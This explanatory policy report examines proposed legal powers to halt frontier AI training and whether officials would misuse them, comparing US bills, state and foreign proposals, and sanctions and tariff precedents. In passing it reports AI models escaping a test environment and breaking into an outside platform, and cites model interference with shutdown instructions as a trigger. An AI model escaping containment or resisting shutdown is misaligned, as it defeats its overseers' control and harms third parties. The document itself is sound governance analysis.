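# How likely a legal power to stop AI training is to be used for other purposes

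## What a power to stop AI training is, and what would count as drift

A power to stop AI training, or stop power, is a legal authority that lets a government order a developer to suspend or restrict the training of an AI model. A stop order is a single use of that power against a named developer or model. Supporters want the power because a very capable model might help somebody build a weapon, or escape its developer's control, before anyone outside the company could react. Critics fear that officials would come to use it for other purposes: to steer industry, win trade concessions, control the content that models produce, or help one company against another.

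Legislators began to consider the idea seriously in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anadolu Agency said the incident was the immediate trigger for a bill on emergency shutdowns in the US House of Representatives. A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House on the same day as the first.

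### What a stop order would halt

A developer trains a model by running very large quantities of text, code and other data through a network of numerical parameters (the weights), adjusting the weights slightly after each batch until the network predicts the data well. The developer then tunes the model on selected examples (fine-tuning), and after that has it attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). A frontier model is a general-purpose model among those trained with the most computing power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

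Nvidia's H100, a chip commonly used for AI training, sustains perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 16,000 chips about six months, or 100,000 chips about a month. Few companies can pay for that, and it is hard to hide, since 100,000 such chips draw well over 100 megawatts and need large buildings. An official who wants to halt a run therefore knows whom to serve with an order and roughly where the machines are. This may change, because developers can spread a run over several sites and better methods get the same performance from fewer operations.

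Pausing a training run is fairly simple technically. Chips fail often in a run of this size, so developers regularly save a copy of the weights, and a company that receives an order can stop and later resume from the latest copy. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, an order would name the developer and the model, describe the restrictions, set a timeline for compliance and state the conditions for lifting it. It would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and joins the developer in the forbidden work, which could include the cloud company that owns the data centre. By default it would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model that got a substantial part of its training from the first one's outputs, so a developer could not continue the same project under a new name.

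A provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination, could last up to 45 days. A final order, which needs a written finding, could last up to 90 days, and the Secretary of Commerce could renew it with a new finding. If a developer rented 100,000 chips at three dollars an hour each and left them idle for the first 45 days, the rent would come to about $320 million. In practice, the developer would move most of the chips to other work, and its lead over rivals would be harder to recover than the money.

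Section 8 allows orders that fall short of a complete halt. They can apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", to particular purposes, or only where specified safeguards are missing. This is sensible if the aim is to do no more damage than the danger requires, but it also gives an official more room to design an order that serves some other aim.

### The instruments in December 2026

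Five instruments come up repeatedly in the debate. Only one of them is already law, and it does not reach training.

| Instrument | Who could give the order | What the order could stop | Does it reach training? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Secretary of Commerce | Development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model | Yes | House bill, in committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Secretary of Homeland Security | The running of a model and access to it | No | House bill, in committee |
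| California proposal | State officials | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic threat | Apparently, in part | Recommendations and a draft bill in November |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Supply of a general-purpose model on the EU market | No | In force |
| Amendment to the UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | UK government | Data centres and AI models | Yes, through the data centre | Proposed in May; bill before Parliament in July |

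The FRONTIER Act contains the clearest stop power of the five. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. The Secretary of Commerce could act on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, before any harm had occurred. He would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that official's agreement.

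However, the bill never defines "development", and elsewhere it lists development and training as if they were different things. It also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, which leaves some doubt about a training run that has not yet crossed it. A developer's lawyers would surely raise both points, but they would probably lose. The bill counts any company that has "initiated the training" of such a model as a frontier developer. It also extends orders to fine-tuned and derived models, which would make little sense if the power did not cover training.

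The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, deals with models already in use. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after a "covered incident", such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down. The bill lists actions that an order may include: stopping inference (running a model to produce answers), cutting off users, and shutting the system down. Halting training is not on the list. However, the list is not exhaustive, and reinforcement learning requires running the model, so an inventive official might argue that an order could also stop some training. The bill would not cover a company that trains models and sells nothing, because it applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from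 the technology, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The two bills also differ in how far officials could extend the powers they grant. FRONTIER orders expire unless the Secretary makes a new finding, whereas the Kill Switch Act sets no end date. Homeland Security would also update the Kill Switch Act's definitions of covered companies and systems by rule every year. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the power to smaller models. However, the FRONTIER Act bases orders on a forecast of harm, which leaves more to an official's judgement than requiring an incident first would.

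The FRONTIER Act would also close off other routes to the same result. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes section 8 as the only means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The rule would not cover restrictions that officials justified by foreign policy or ordinary export control. In June 2026, for example, Commerce Department export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

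California's plan is harder to classify. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November under which state officials could order an emergency shutdown when a developer refuses to contain a dangerous system. Most accounts mention only shutting models down. However, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, includes halts to training among the containment measures developers would have to prepare, and mentions a power to limit the computing that companies devote to automated research. If that is right, the plan covers training at least in part.

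The recommendations are not binding, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the state has no such authority today. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation to change that and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). A federal FRONTIER Act would probably not block this legislation, because its exclusivity rule binds federal officials and it would override state law only on transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

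Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model meet its legal duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. These powers took effect in August 2026. They do not cover a training run in progress, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. However, the prospect of exclusion from the European market may well affect what a company chooses to train.

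Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* describes a British amendment, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed in May, that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. Turning off a data centre would stop any training inside it, even if that was not the main aim of the amendment's supporters.

Some related measures do not create a power to stop training. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the American AI Security Act of November 2026 would make the release of a powerful model depend on a review by the National Security Agency. Training could go ahead in the meantime. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

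The American bills will lapse if the 119th Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and a sponsor who wants to continue would have to introduce a new bill in the next Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants shutdown powers passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress, though his bill was still in committee in late November.

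The next Congress may be friendlier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers, but Trump keeps his veto. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an outlook from the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain. The July 2026 wording may therefore never take effect, but it remains the most detailed evidence of what an American stop power would look like.

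### Drift and its neighbours

Mission drift occurs when a power that the legislature granted for one purpose comes to be used for others without a new decision by the legislature. The original purpose of a stop power is to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. Using it for any other purpose is a secondary use.

Drift closely resembles what surveillance scholars call function creep, in which officials set up a database for one task and gradually find others for it. In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), Bert-Jaap Koops, a scholar of law and technology at Tilburg University, asks why people call some expansions of a system creep and others innovation. He defines function creep as an imperceptibly transformative, and therefore contestable, change in a data-processing system's proper activity. The change must be one of kind, and people must fail to notice that it is, so the debate it calls for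 never takes place.

Koops wrote about data systems, and the analysis fits a legal power imperfectly. Officials can put a database to a new use without issuing any formal document, whereas each stop order is a separate act, dated and signed. People could still miss a change in the reasons for the orders, since each one might cite the same statutory danger in the same words even after other considerations had begun to decide the matter. A stated legal ground that is not the real reason for an order is a pretext. Drift often involves pretexts, but it does not require conscious deceit, since officials with a loose definition of danger and a pressing trade dispute may persuade themselves that the dispute involves such a danger.

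Honest error differs from drift because the official is still pursuing the right purpose. A Secretary who halts a run because test results point to a biological weapons risk, and later learns that the tests were faulty, has misjudged the danger. Open abuse is also different from drift. An official who announces that he is stopping a company's training because its chief executive insulted the president has openly broken the law, and a court does not need to look for a hidden motive.

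A legislature's vote to widen a power is not drift either, even if the vote is unwise. The EU created its Eurodac database of asylum seekers' fingerprints to settle which country should handle a claim, and in 2013 EU legislators voted to let police search it. Usage varies, and writers on surveillance often cite Eurodac as function creep. The narrower definition excludes it, which separates the complaint that a new purpose is bad from the complaint that nobody approved it.

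Four secondary uses of a stop power seem most likely. The first is industrial policy, which means using orders to influence what an industry builds and where. For example, a Secretary might suspend a training run at a company's data centre in the Gulf and lift the order once the company agrees to build its next data centre in Ohio. The second is trade leverage, which means using orders to put pressure on a foreign government. Officials might forbid a developer to train a model for customers in one country until that country drops its tax on digital services. The third is content control, which means using orders to change what a model tells its users. An order might halt fine-tuning and name a change in the model's answers about an election as the "corrective action". The fourth is competitive advantage, which means using orders to help some companies at the expense of others. Officials might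 hold up one developer's run for 90 days while a rival with ties to the administration completes a similar one. These uses can overlap, and a single order might serve all four.

### A test for a single order

Mixed motives are normal in government, so a secondary benefit is weak evidence of drift. The useful test is whether the government would have issued the order in the same form, and for as long, without that benefit. An order that pleases a developer's rivals passes if the government would have issued it because of the danger alone. An order can fail because of its form, for example if it bars only foreign users from a model that is equally dangerous at home. It can also fail because of its length, for example if officials renewed it because trade talks were still going on.

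American courts ask a similar question when an official had both lawful and unlawful reasons for a decision. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court asked whether a school board would have declined to rehire a teacher even if he had not exercised his right to free speech. The test works less well when a Secretary spares a favoured company, because there is no order to examine, only the contrast with companies he did not spare.

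Outsiders can seldom answer the question directly. It concerns a decision that nobody made, in circumstances that did not arise, and several officials with different motives may have contributed to the actual decision. The technical evidence is likely to consist of trade secrets or classified material. The most telling evidence would be what the model would have done had its training continued, and a successful stop prevents anyone from learning that.

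Occasionally the real reasons come out. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court concluded that the Commerce Secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived. But by then the challengers had obtained internal emails and sworn testimony, and the dispute had run for more than a year, several times as long as a 90-day order would last.

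In most cases, then, outsiders have to judge from the features of the power itself. They can ask whether anyone outside the government can verify the trigger, how useful an order would be as a bargaining chip, how long it can last before someone must justify it again, who gets to see the evidence, and how often a real emergency would arise. These features indicate how easily an official could issue an order on a pretext and how likely anyone would be to notice, though they can't prove that a particular order was a pretext.

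## Three views of the risk

Almost everyone who writes about a stop power agrees that officials could misuse it. Critics at the R Street Institute and the Cato Institute, two free-market think tanks in Washington, expect misuse unless the law tightly limits the power or withholds it. The sponsors of the American bills, along with some legal and national security writers, believe that careful drafting would contain the problem and that the government already has a similar power with looser limits. Campaigners for a halt to frontier AI would accept some misuse because they think being unable to stop is far more dangerous. Many of these people were considering models already in use, and parts of their reasoning change when the order is to stop training.

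### The power would drift

Adam Thierer, a technology fellow at R Street, makes the bluntest prediction. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, an article from July 2026, he says it is "very unlikely" that officials could use the bill fast enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. He thinks the measure "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways", or to create problems that nobody anticipates. Together with a post that R Street published after the June order against Anthropic, his remarks amount to this argument:

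1. A government will seldom manage to use a shutdown power quickly enough to stop a real emergency.
2. In the wrong hands, a power to switch off an information technology can do great damage.
3. Once one administration has used such a power, it stays available to every later one, against any company that becomes inconvenient.
4. Therefore, the power will probably do more harm through misuse than good through prevention.

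The first premise is weaker for training than for a model that is already attacking someone's servers. A frontier training run lasts weeks or months, so even a slow official could stop it if someone noticed the danger in time.

To support the second premise, Thierer cites the First Amendment and calls a mandatory kill switch over a communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". The article in Reason describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because people feared it would threaten free speech. The episode shows that the worry dates back to at least 2010, but Congress never granted the power, so there is no record of how officials would have used it.

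The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The R Street Institute post describes an export-control order like the one in June as "a standing policy tool" that requires no proof of actual harm. It also objects that officials restricted a company the administration already disliked but left alone a rival's model with the same weakness. But much of this objection concerns the lack of criteria and notice, which a statute could supply, and the post ends by asking for durable, predictable frameworks. Its evidence is stronger against improvised powers than against a carefully written law.

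Some of the harms Thierer fears would occur without drift, even if every official used the power honestly. He expects companies to treat the government's requirements as a "false baseline of safety" and stop trying to exceed them, and he expects Chinese developers, whom American law does not bind, to gain ground.

The Cato Institute takes a less absolute position. In an October 2026 post, it accepts that an AI emergency could justify immediate action, but argues that legislators should set the rules "before anyone is tempted to abuse them". The post is mainly about state governors. Legislators wrote many state emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but these laws cover almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and often let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. During the Covid-19 pandemic, courts and legislatures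 settled the limits of these powers only after governors had used them. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

Cato's post proposes several reforms. Legislators would define the trigger objectively, so that a governor would need verifiable findings to declare an emergency, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a laboratory's internal warning that no outsider had examined would not be enough. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short window, such as 14 days. Even a ratified declaration would expire after a fixed period, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The legislature would also specify which emergency tools apply to AI incidents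 and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated statutes. The post argues that a governor could still act in the first hours of a real crisis.

The FRONTIER Act would satisfy only some of this. Congress would never vote on an order, and the Secretary would not need an independent body to agree with his finding. Even a provisional order could last about three times as long as Cato's suggested window.

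Gregory Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, argues that most of the limits legislatures put on emergency powers after the pandemic paralyse governors in a crisis without making them more accountable, and that in some states gerrymandered legislatures used these limits to defeat the will of most voters. He prefers automatic legislative sessions and direct review by the electorate to arbitrary powers to end an emergency. His objection applies less to limits on a power to stop AI training, since these would leave the rest of a government's emergency response intact. But legislators can be partisan too, and a vote on whether one company may resume training would attract lobbying from its rivals.

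A federal version would also face a constitutional limit. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been unable to cancel an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president. Cato's approach avoids this problem because an order ends without a vote if it isn't ratified.

### A narrow statute would drift less

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, draws the opposite lesson from the June order. Washington, he writes, "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument", with no defined thresholds of risk and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more guarded. A law professor at the University of Minnesota, he finds a plausible legal basis for the June letter but calls it "standardless". If the government is going to switch frontier models on and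 off, he concludes, Congress must establish "meaningful standards and a defined process". The shared argument is roughly this:

1. The government can already take a frontier model out of use through laws written for other purposes, and in a perceived emergency it will.
2. Those laws contain no definition of a dangerous model and no graded remedies, and officials can use them without publishing their evidence.
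3. Officials find it harder to act on a pretext when a statute demands a written finding, a deadline, a proportionate remedy and review by a court.
4. Therefore, a narrow statute would produce less drift than the present arrangements.

Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) develops the third premise in the most detail. Rasser, who is at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a national security think tank, wants Congress to create an agency that evaluates models and, separately, a narrow power to act on the agency's findings. He argues that without the power, the government will keep using emergency tools that fit poorly, and that without the agency, its remedies won't be based on tested findings.

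Rasser's agency could carry out a review within 72 hours for an acute threat and then issue a temporary order. Independent validation and a written determination would have to follow within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. The remedy would be a patch and monitoring for a narrow flaw, restricted access for a more serious one, and an emergency order only for an acute threat to national security.

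Critics expect companies or politicians to capture any such agency. Rasser answers that "the status quo is the capture scenario", because the June order began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, require unclassified findings, accredit several competing evaluators, and fund the agency from public money instead of industry fees. He would also have the agency expire unless Congress reauthorised it.

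This is a good answer to someone who prefers the status quo, but it applies to a different agency from the one in the FRONTIER Act. The bill does provide for an expedited hearing at which the government carries the burden of proof, and for withdrawing an order once the risk has passed. But its Under Secretary for AI Security would have no fixed term, and the bill appropriates no money for the office. Fixed terms may offer little protection anyway, because the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body Rasser would build on, has only about 30 staff.

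Lieu's bill relies on a different kind of narrowness. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a graduated response that matches the severity of the incident, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. An article on the office's website adds that the bill would generally cover only models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These limits protect small developers but do less to prevent the power from being used for other purposes, because the few companies still covered are the ones an official would most want leverage over.

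Anthropic, which received the June letter, also wants a statute. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein notes that days earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, together with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The company has an interest in predictable rules, since it had just lost two products because of the letter, which gave no details. Its argument may still be right, but support from a large developer is weak evidence that a statute would treat smaller competitors fairly.

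Anthropic, Amodei and Rasser were all writing about deployment. Rasser's 72-hour review depends on the agency already having test results from a pre-release review, so that it can check a specific claim against them. A model still in training would usually have no such results. An order to stop training would therefore rest on less evidence, and a court or an outside evaluator would have less to examine. This makes the case for a narrow statute weaker for training than for deployment.

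The argument also depends on officials giving up the older tools once they have a new one. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity rule would only partly achieve this, because it leaves export control available. If officials kept both powers, Congress would have expanded their authority instead of replacing an older tool.

### Being unable to stop is worse

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a treaty for it. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and would approve and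 monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They defend it as follows:

1. Developers may soon build superintelligence, and nobody knows how to control it.
2. Even a 10 per cent chance that this ends in human extinction is unacceptable.
3. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so governments must be able to stop training well short of the danger.
4. Without a halt, a handful of people would control the most powerful technology ever built, which threatens liberty more than the powers that a halt requires.
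5. Therefore, governments should take those powers, even though some officials may abuse them.

Scher and colleagues offer their fourth premise as a reply to the fear of misuse. They concede that parts of the treaty "could be misused for authoritarian abuse", naming the centralised computing, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They also estimate that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, with little public oversight. To limit abuse, they suggest multilateral controls, a narrow scope for each authority, and transparency.

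Six months earlier, Barnett and Scher (2025) gave a less confident comparison in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI on demand, before anyone has decided to use it. They rate four possible futures for the risk of a lasting bad outcome, such as a stable authoritarian regime. They give "Mid" to building an Off Switch and then halting, "Mid" to light regulation of private companies, and "High" to a race led by the US government. On these ratings, a halt is safer for liberty than a national AI project but no safer than something like the present arrangement. The claim that a halt protects liberty therefore depends on the claim that light regulation will not last, which Barnett and Scher also make.

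In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a ban. "Isn't this handing too much power to governments?", a page on the book's website, points out that governments can already ban dangerous technologies and have banned chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. It acknowledges that the bar for state intervention should be high. It also favours treaties that would bar governments, too, from building superintelligence. This would remove one motive for misuse, since a state with no project of its own has less to gain from delaying others' projects.

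Unlike a power to stop one company, a rule that forbids everyone to train above a fixed threshold gives officials little choice over whom to stop, and so little opportunity to use it for other purposes. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky asks for a line drawn "sharply and conservatively", and for lawful force that is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Under MIRI's draft treaty, officials would be more likely to show favouritism when approving runs below the prohibited level. Yudkowsky also argues that ruining a single AI company would achieve nothing, because others would buy the chips. If he is right, a stop order against one developer would rarely help to halt AI development, and would deserve suspicion even from people who want a halt.

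*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a similar bill, which would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had established clear rules. Congress would decide to stop development, but officials could prolong the pause by writing the rules slowly.

ControlAI, a campaign group, also wants emergency powers that leave the decision to officials. Its paper *An AI 'Kill Switch'* calls for national and international means of quickly shutting down AI development and deployment. It recommends regular drills, such as stopping all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, but does not discuss how a government might misuse the switch. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group helped propose the British amendment on data centres, which would apply in "AI security and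 operational emergencies". Operational emergencies could include many events that are not catastrophic.

The group's allies sometimes state the purpose even more broadly. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, supports a power to shut AI systems down "when they threaten national security". Alex Sobel, the MP who proposed the British amendment, has joined more than 125 parliamentarians in backing the group's call for binding rules, and also calls superintelligence a national security threat. He defended the amendment in an article titled "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch". Sovereignty is a different aim from preventing a catastrophe, and a minister who took sovereignty seriously might well use the power to pressure a foreign company.

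Scher and colleagues raise a similar difficulty. They note that a halt would also help with mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, so people unconcerned about losing control of AI may support it, and that world leaders may want progress on these problems before they lift it. If a legislature openly adopted these aims, pursuing them would not be drift. If the law mentioned only catastrophe, some of its supporters would still want officials to keep orders in force for other reasons.

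Halt advocates also see the courts differently from Rasser, who counts on litigation to keep officials honest. In a study that MIRI's Aaron Scher supervised, Alex Mark examines challenges to AI restrictions under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, and how lawmakers could prepare for them. He worries that litigation could invalidate restrictions that public safety requires.

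### Where the views part

The deepest factual disagreement is over which precedent a stop power would follow. Critics expect it to be used like sanctions and tariffs, which presidents have used for many purposes. Lieu compares it to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars, where an agency acts on technical findings about a particular product. A post from LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the critics some support. It predicts that AI crises would justify broad presidential action and that courts would defer to it, as they have in emergencies since the Civil War.

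The views also differ on whether declining to pass a statute would keep officials from having the power. Thierer's opposition makes most sense if officials would usually be unable to act without a statute. Lieu and Rasser reply that officials have already acted without one. The answer depends largely on how broadly courts let officials apply export-control law, and on whether a new statute would replace the existing powers or add to them.

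The problem of opaque triggers is harder to solve, because the Cato Institute and MIRI may both be right. Cato wants findings that outsiders can verify, and MIRI says nobody can yet predict when dangerous abilities will appear. If both are right, a trigger that anyone can check, such as a computing threshold, will measure danger poorly, and one that tries to measure danger will depend on an official's judgement.

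The three views also differ on the leverage a government would gain over AI companies. In R Street's view, a few of these companies are so important that a government would be tempted to threaten one with an order. Supporters of a statute hope that short deadlines and graded remedies would make the threat less useful. MIRI's researchers think the companies are on course to hold far too much power themselves, so they have less reason to mind a government being able to restrain those companies.

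Secrecy makes it easier to act quickly but harder for outsiders to scrutinize the decision. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off* warns that a shutdown power becomes a political or commercial weapon if too few people hold it, and useless in an emergency if too many do. Rasser would allow classified reviews but require unclassified findings, which helps only if the published findings include enough detail for an outsider to test them.

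Finally, they disagree about what follows if real emergencies are rare. Lieu presents a shutdown as a last resort, and ControlAI hopes that nobody will ever need one. A critic would find this alarming, because even a few improper orders could outnumber the proper ones. An advocate of a halt would reply that counting orders is the wrong measure, because one proper order could outweigh any number of improper ones.

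## What sanctions and tariff powers show

Critics who expect a power to stop AI training to be used for other purposes compare it to two American laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the main statute behind US economic sanctions. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. Presidents have used both for purposes far from what Congress seems to have expected.

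These laws are not a fair sample of emergency powers, though. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) describes IEEPA as one of 117 statutes that a president can invoke after declaring a national emergency. By January 2024 presidents had invoked it in 70 of 79 declarations, so most of the other statutes have seen little use. Two conspicuous cases are not enough to calculate how likely a new power is to be used for other purposes, but they are better evidence of why this happens. The comparison deserves weight only if presidents stretched these laws for reasons that would also apply to a power to stop AI training.

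### Emergencies that seldom end

IEEPA lets a president freeze property and forbid transactions after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come at least in substantial part from abroad. The president must consult Congress and report to it, but the Congressional Research Service notes that no agency has to investigate or find any facts before he acts.

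Congress passed IEEPA to limit the powers in an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which gave the president control over dealings with wartime enemies. In the 1930s Congress extended that law to peacetime emergencies, and later presidents used it to deter the hoarding of gold and to limit foreign investment in American companies. Government lawyers also cited it in court to defend a temporary tariff on all imports. In the 1970s, congressional committees found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. Congress responded with several safeguards that people now propose for a stop power, including reports to Congress, regular decisions on whether to continue an emergency, and a way for Congress to end one by its own vote. The House report on IEEPA described emergencies as "by their nature rare and brief".

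Presidents have declared emergencies under IEEPA often, and many have lasted for years. In a September 2025 update, Casey and colleagues counted 77 declarations, 46 of them still in force. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists two more from January 2026, over Venezuelan oil revenue and Cuba. Emergencies declared in the 1980s lasted four years on average, compared with 11 years for those declared in the 1990s and 15 for those declared in the 2000s. The first, which Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Tehran, is still in force, largely as a legal basis for settling who owns the Shah's assets.

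The safeguards failed for fairly ordinary reasons. Since *INS v. Chadha*, Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end an emergency. As of January 2024, no emergency had ended without the president's assent. Yearly renewal takes only a short published notice, and some experts consider it a formality. In 2014 Barack Obama ended the original protections for an Iraqi development fund but kept the underlying emergency in place, and Donald Trump renewed it again in May 2026.

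Presidents also widened the range of targets. The early orders dealt with governments and countries. In 1990 George H. W. Bush declared an emergency over chemical and biological weapons without naming a country, and in 1995 Bill Clinton targeted individual foreign drug traffickers. A 2001 order on the Western Balkans left out the word "foreign", so American citizens could be targets too.

Congress approved much of this growth, so that part is not mission drift. Since 1986 lawmakers have repeatedly told presidents to impose sanctions under IEEPA, for example over corruption in Nicaragua, and some scholars regard the Act as a quick way to carry out what Congress wants. Other uses fit the definition better, such as the emergency Ronald Reagan declared over South Africa in 1985. Congress was preparing sanctions that he opposed, and his order closely resembled the bill. Apartheid was decades old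 by then, so the approaching vote explains the timing better than any new threat does.

The tariffs of 2025 were a much bigger step, since no earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs. On 1 February, Trump declared emergencies over illicit drugs and illegal immigration and imposed tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. The Congressional Research Service's *Court Decisions Regarding Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* records a separate emergency on 2 April over "a lack of reciprocity" in trade. The resulting tariffs started at 10 per cent for all trading partners, and the duties on certain Chinese goods reached 145 per cent, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). In July, Trump declared an emergency over Brazil, partly because of the prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, a Trump ally.

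The Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs on 20 February 2026, holding by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates the President's IEEPA Tariffs*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, the Court reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. If Congress had meant to hand over that power in IEEPA, the Court said, it would have done so expressly, as it did in other tariff laws. The Court did not decide whether drug trafficking or a trade deficit was really an emergency.

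By then importers had paid an estimated $175 billion, according to Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled, because lower courts had ruled against the government but suspended their own decisions. The administration then turned to other laws. BCLP's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Key Trump Administration Tariffs* reports that it announced new global tariffs the same day under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, and that it could keep its steel and aluminium tariffs under Section 232. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had predicted something like this in his dissent, writing that other statutes "might justify most (if not all)" of the tariffs, as quoted by the law firm Robinson Cole. The Brennan Center list shows that in March Trump continued the trade-deficit emergency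 for another year, although he had already ended the tariffs he had declared it to impose.

### A law that lay idle for thirty years

Section 232 requires more procedure than IEEPA. The Secretary of Commerce has up to 270 days to investigate whether imports of a product threaten to impair national security, and must consult the Secretary of Defense. If the Secretary of Commerce finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026) gives the figures for investigations up to early September 2026. For actions before 2017, the table also uses the report's 2021 edition.

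| Period | Investigations | Threats found | What presidents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 to 1994 | 24 | 8 | Five actions on oil, and voluntary export limits on machine tools |
| 1995 to 2016 | 2 | 1 | Nothing |
| First Trump administration | 8 opened, 7 completed | 6 | Tariffs on steel and aluminium, and talks about other goods |
| Biden administration | 1 | 1 | Supply-chain measures for magnets |
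| Second Trump administration | 13 opened, 9 completed | 9 | Tariffs on cars, trucks, copper, timber, semiconductors and medicines, among other measures |

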